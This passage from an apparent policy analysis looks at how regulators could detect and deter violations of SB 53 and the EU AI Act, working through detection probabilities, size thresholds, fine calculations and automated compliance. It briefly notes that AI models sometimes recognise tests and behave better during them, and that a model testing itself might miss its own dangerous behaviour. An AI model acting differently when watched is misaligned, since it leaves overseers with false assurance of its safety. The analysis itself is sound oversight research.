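### How often regulators would catch a violation

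There seems to be no published estimate of how often regulators detect violations of AI safety rules. To make one, a researcher would have to know how many violations went undetected. The publicly known incidents of summer 2026 don't help much, because they leave out any that stayed hidden.

The chance of detection probably varies greatly from rule to rule. Anyone can see that a developer hasn't published a required report. Outsiders can sometimes compare published documents and notice a possible breach, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Skipped or badly run internal tests are much harder to discover. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example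 on how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

Inspectors with access to a model may still miss what is wrong with it. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible, so the Commission may have a legal right to more access than its inspectors know how to use. AI models also sometimes recognise tests and behave better during them, so a good result may make a model look safer than it is.

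Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how well testing tracks the danger from AI systems as they improve. In their simulations, testing may underestimate how dangerous the systems are, or it may be slow to show that one has crossed a threshold at which the government should act. Competition between developers and uncertainty about how capabilities will develop make both failures more likely. The model is theoretical, so a regulator can't take a value of p from it.

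Inspectors may not find a dangerous capability until after a model is released. Suppose they test a developer's models every three months, and each round of tests has a 60 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous capability. If the capability appears at a random time between tests, inspectors take three and a half months on average to find it, with a one in five chance of finding it within a month. A developer that released the model a month after the capability appeared would therefore usually do so before inspectors found it. The average delay would be longer if a capability missed in one round was likely to be missed in the next too. Testing each model just before its release would help, but dangerous models can also do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

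A test may also reveal a danger even when the developer has broken no rule. Under SB 53, the attorney general would still have to show that the developer had failed to follow its framework, misled the public or failed to submit a required report.

Reports from insiders may be the cheapest way to improve detection. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and companies that build products on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows that a test never took place can tell the AI Office which records to demand. Such tips could be especially valuable to a small staff, but they depend on employees who are willing to risk their careers.

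### Which firms the thresholds cover

Both laws sort firms by size, which is easier to observe than safety. The computing power behind a model roughly indicates what it can do, and revenue roughly indicates what its developer can afford, but neither measures how careful the developer is.

SB 53's $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that has trained a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. But it faces no civil penalty under that part of the law if it does none of these things. This saves small, safe firms a good deal of money, and it also means that SB 53 does little to deter a small, dangerous firm, however powerful its model is.

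Because the law judges a company's size by its revenue in the previous calendar year, it can treat a very large company as small. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 2027. Its first successful model could reach millions of people before the law required the developer to have a safety framework.

The computing threshold also misses some risky work. SB 53 covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. A firm that cheaply removed the safeguards from someone else's published model would probably fall outside the law, as would a developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing power. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that matter. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every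 year, starting by January 2027, but the department can't change the threshold on its own.

The EU's rules are more flexible. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less. Its fines can also be large for small firms. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any firm with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €20 million in revenue could therefore be fined three-quarters of it. If this developer would gain 5 per cent of a month's revenue from a violation, about €83,000, a 0.6 per cent chance of detection and a fine of that size would be enough to deter it.

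The maximum fine deters a small developer much more strongly than it deters one that has grown twelvefold in a year. It also makes false alarms more frightening for small, safe firms. The Commission can correct for this because it must set a proportionate fine, but a start-up can't be sure in advance how lenient the Commission will be.

The AI Office could use size to decide which firms it must watch, but it would also need to look at test results, past incidents and how well developers answer its questions to decide which to inspect closely. Choosing by size alone would send inspectors to large, careful firms as often as to large, careless ones. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a letter urging active enforcement, who wants the office to focus its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. This fits the earlier argument for strict inspection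 where a violation could do great harm.

### Cheaper compliance

A regulator can also reach the deterrence threshold if complying becomes cheaper, because a firm then gains less from breaking the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and with little human help. These tasks could include drafting reports, monitoring systems and checking whether a company has followed its own procedures.

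In the illustration, a safety step delayed a release by half a month, costing the developer $283 million. If automation cut the delay to five days, the cost would fall to about $94 million. With a $1.5 billion maximum fine, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation would then fall from 19 to about 6 per cent. Even the $168 million fine based on 2025 turnover could deter the violation if the chance of detection were at least 56 per cent, but SB 53's penalty would still be far too small.

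Automating compliance could help small firms most. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a firm earning $100 million and less than 0.01 per cent for one earning $68 billion. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could pass some rules now that take effect only when AI can largely automate compliance, which would reduce the risk of burdening firms too early. For a very dangerous technology, however, the delay could be worse than the burden, because the danger might arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap.

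Cheaper paperwork won't necessarily make violations less attractive. For some tests, the tester has to watch how a model behaves over weeks, or how people use it. In a close race, even a five-day delay could decide who releases first. The tools that make paperwork cheaper could also help a violator produce a convincing compliance file, which would lower p as well as G.

A developer might also use a model to test that same model's safety. If the model had a fault that made it misjudge dangerous behaviour, it could miss that behaviour when testing itself. Regulators could guard against this by rerunning a random sample of the tests with different tools. Automation would make those checks take less staff time too, which matters for an office with about 70 people in its compliance and safety teams.
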